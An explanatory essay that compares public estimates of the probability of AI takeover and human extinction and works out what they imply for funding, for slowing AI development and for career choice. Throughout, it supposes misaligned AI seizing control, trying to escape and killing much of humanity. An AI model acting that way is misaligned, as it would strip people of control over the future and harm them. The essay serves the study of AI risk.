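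Christiano thinks there is no set of past events from which to calculate the probability of AI takeover, as an insurer would from past accidents, and said that someone might reasonably answer 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to find one by collecting kinds of events that a takeover or extinction might resemble. By his estimates, AI control over much of the world is far more likely than human extinction. He called the exercise rough and said it needed many judgement calls. The answer depends largely on the choice of comparison, since earlier inventions that frightened people suggest a low probability and the arrival of a more capable species suggests a high one.

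Financial interests may also influence the figures. According to Infobae, the technology site Gizmodo observed that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise funds, but thought it cynical to treat this as the whole explanation. AI companies have an even larger financial interest in people believing that the danger is manageable.

### What the best-known estimates measure

Most people who state a probability in public give one overall judgement rather than multiplying several probabilities together. They often do this in an interview or a social media post, and audiences then compare the number to other people's. The table shows how much these numbers differ.

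| Who | What would happen | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Over 10% |
| Karnofsky, July 2025 | Things fail to go well | None given | People remain reckless | About 50% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None stated | About 35% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
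| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | None stated | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research. The estimate from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, appears in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Christiano's September figures come from Gizmodo via Infobae.

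Which of two estimates is higher can depend on the periods they cover. Christiano's 15 per cent is less than half of Shlegeris's 35, but it covers three years instead of ten. If the yearly chance stayed the same, 15 per cent in three years would become 42 per cent in ten (1 − 0.85<sup>10/3</sup>). That chance may change, since the danger could fall sharply once people had learned to control very capable AI.

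Christiano has also become more worried. In September he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI progress would speed up and keep speeding up, and by November he gave about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. If all of the three-year risk came from that acceleration, the change would raise his estimate of that risk from 15 per cent to 20 per cent.

His 50 per cent estimate assumes that developers will go as fast as possible, which he hopes they won't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance they do, and that going slower would cut the risk of takeover from 50 to 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 34 per cent (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%), almost the same as Shlegeris's figure. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that the chance of losing control was "way above 50%" in the next few decades, but he was also assuming a condition, a completely unrestrained race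 to build billions of superintelligent robots.

Karnofsky's even odds cover the widest range of outcomes. In the interview where he gave them, with 80,000 Hours podcast host Robert Wiblin, he worried about AI taking over, about AI so loyal that it puts psychopaths in charge, and about people treating AIs badly. Someone who thought AI takeover unlikely could therefore still share his figure.

### From takeover to extinction

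The largest gap is between losing control and dying. Greenblatt, who is Shlegeris's colleague, makes a rough estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI took over, he would expect about half of the people now alive to die as a result. He puts the chance that humanity dies out within 300 years of the takeover at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die:

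25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because keeping people alive would probably delay a powerful AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight wish to keep humans alive might therefore be enough, and he gives about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have such a wish or some outside incentive to act as if it did. But he thinks AI might still kill many people to make its takeover succeed. One reader accepted the logic but put the chance of AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make extinction much more likely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because humans would fight back instead of waiting for factories to crowd them out.

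These differences change what the public estimates mean. Shlegeris gives a 35 per cent chance of takeover and mostly agrees with Greenblatt, which implies roughly a 9 per cent chance of extinction (35% × 25%). That is close to Hubinger's "over 10%" for extinction, although one headline figure is more than three times the other. For someone who thinks a takeover would kill everyone, as MIRI does, a 35 per cent chance of takeover is also a 35 per cent chance of extinction. Hubinger's figure implies a takeover risk of just over 10 per cent if every takeover ends in extinction, but more than 40 per cent if only a quarter do.

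The periods also differ, since Greenblatt allows 300 years for people to die out and Hubinger allows ten from now. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Christiano also separated the two outcomes, once giving a 22 per cent chance of takeover and a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. People could also die in a war or some other disaster without AI taking over, so the similar figures don't mean that nearly every takeover would be deadly.

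Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about how many people an AI takeover would kill shouldn't change what people do, because the survivors would still have lost control of the future. Longtermists have good reason to accept this argument. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to distinguish between a takeover that kills a quarter of them and one that kills nearly all, though either would kill more people than any war in history.

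### What the numbers imply for funding

Spending on AI safety can be compared with spending on bed nets, which save about 180,000 people per billion dollars. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and future generations are given no weight, then at Thorstad's 0.00002 per cent, eliminating the risk entirely would prevent 1,600 expected deaths. Nets could save that many people for about $9 million. At Garfinkel's 0.4 per cent, the expected deaths rise to 32 million, and a billion dollars spent on AI safety would do as much good as nets if it removed 1/180 of the risk. At Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, removing 1/2,200 of the risk would be enough.

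*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that Garfinkel believes his low estimate justifies major efforts to understand and reduce the risk. Donors who put the risk at 0.4 per cent and donors who put it at 40 per cent could therefore reasonably fund the same research. The main uncertainty for both is still how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove.

### Slowing development

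The size of the risk matters much more when deciding whether to slow AI down. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.4 per cent should therefore reject the delay, but someone who combines Shlegeris's 35 per cent with Greenblatt's expectation that half of humanity would die should accept it if it removed about 1/23 of the danger.

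If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points. A delay could then be worthwhile even if the risk were only 0.4 per cent, but it would have to remove almost a fifth of that risk. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, as long as the delay makes AI safer.

Advocates of a slowdown want different things. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until their security and alignment methods are ready. Kokotajlo presents a plan for a slower transition in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even under that plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Most of the benefits of AI would still come quickly, so this slowdown would sacrifice far less than a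 permanent ban. But if he is wrong about how fast AI would otherwise progress, the rules might be little more than a hindrance.

They also disagree about whether a slowdown is achievable. Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough, including the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. Karnofsky told Wiblin in July 2025 that too many companies wanted to race. He thought progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies. Both claims could be true, since fewer than ten people may be enough but very hard to persuade. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife co-founded the company and is its president, so he has a large financial interest in the view that its staff should stay.

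### Careers and the cost of being wrong

For someone choosing a career, the timing of the greatest danger may matter more than its exact probability. A student who expects it in the next two years has little reason to start a five-year doctorate on the problem, but one who expects it in the 2040s might have good reason to start. Karnofsky says the field now has many well-defined projects and needs lawyers, security specialists and managers as well as researchers. He advises people to choose by personal fit when estimates of their impact are unreliable. That is sensible because it is usually easier to judge whether a job suits someone than how their work would affect the chance of extinction.

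If the alarm is mistaken, moving donations from bed nets to AI safety means that more people die, mostly young children, and talented people may spend years on a problem that would have gone away without their work. A failed prediction of AI takeover in 2027 could also make governments less willing to listen to a better-founded warning in 2035. Some of the work would be useful anyway. For example, better security at AI companies would protect their models from thieves even if no AI ever tried to escape.
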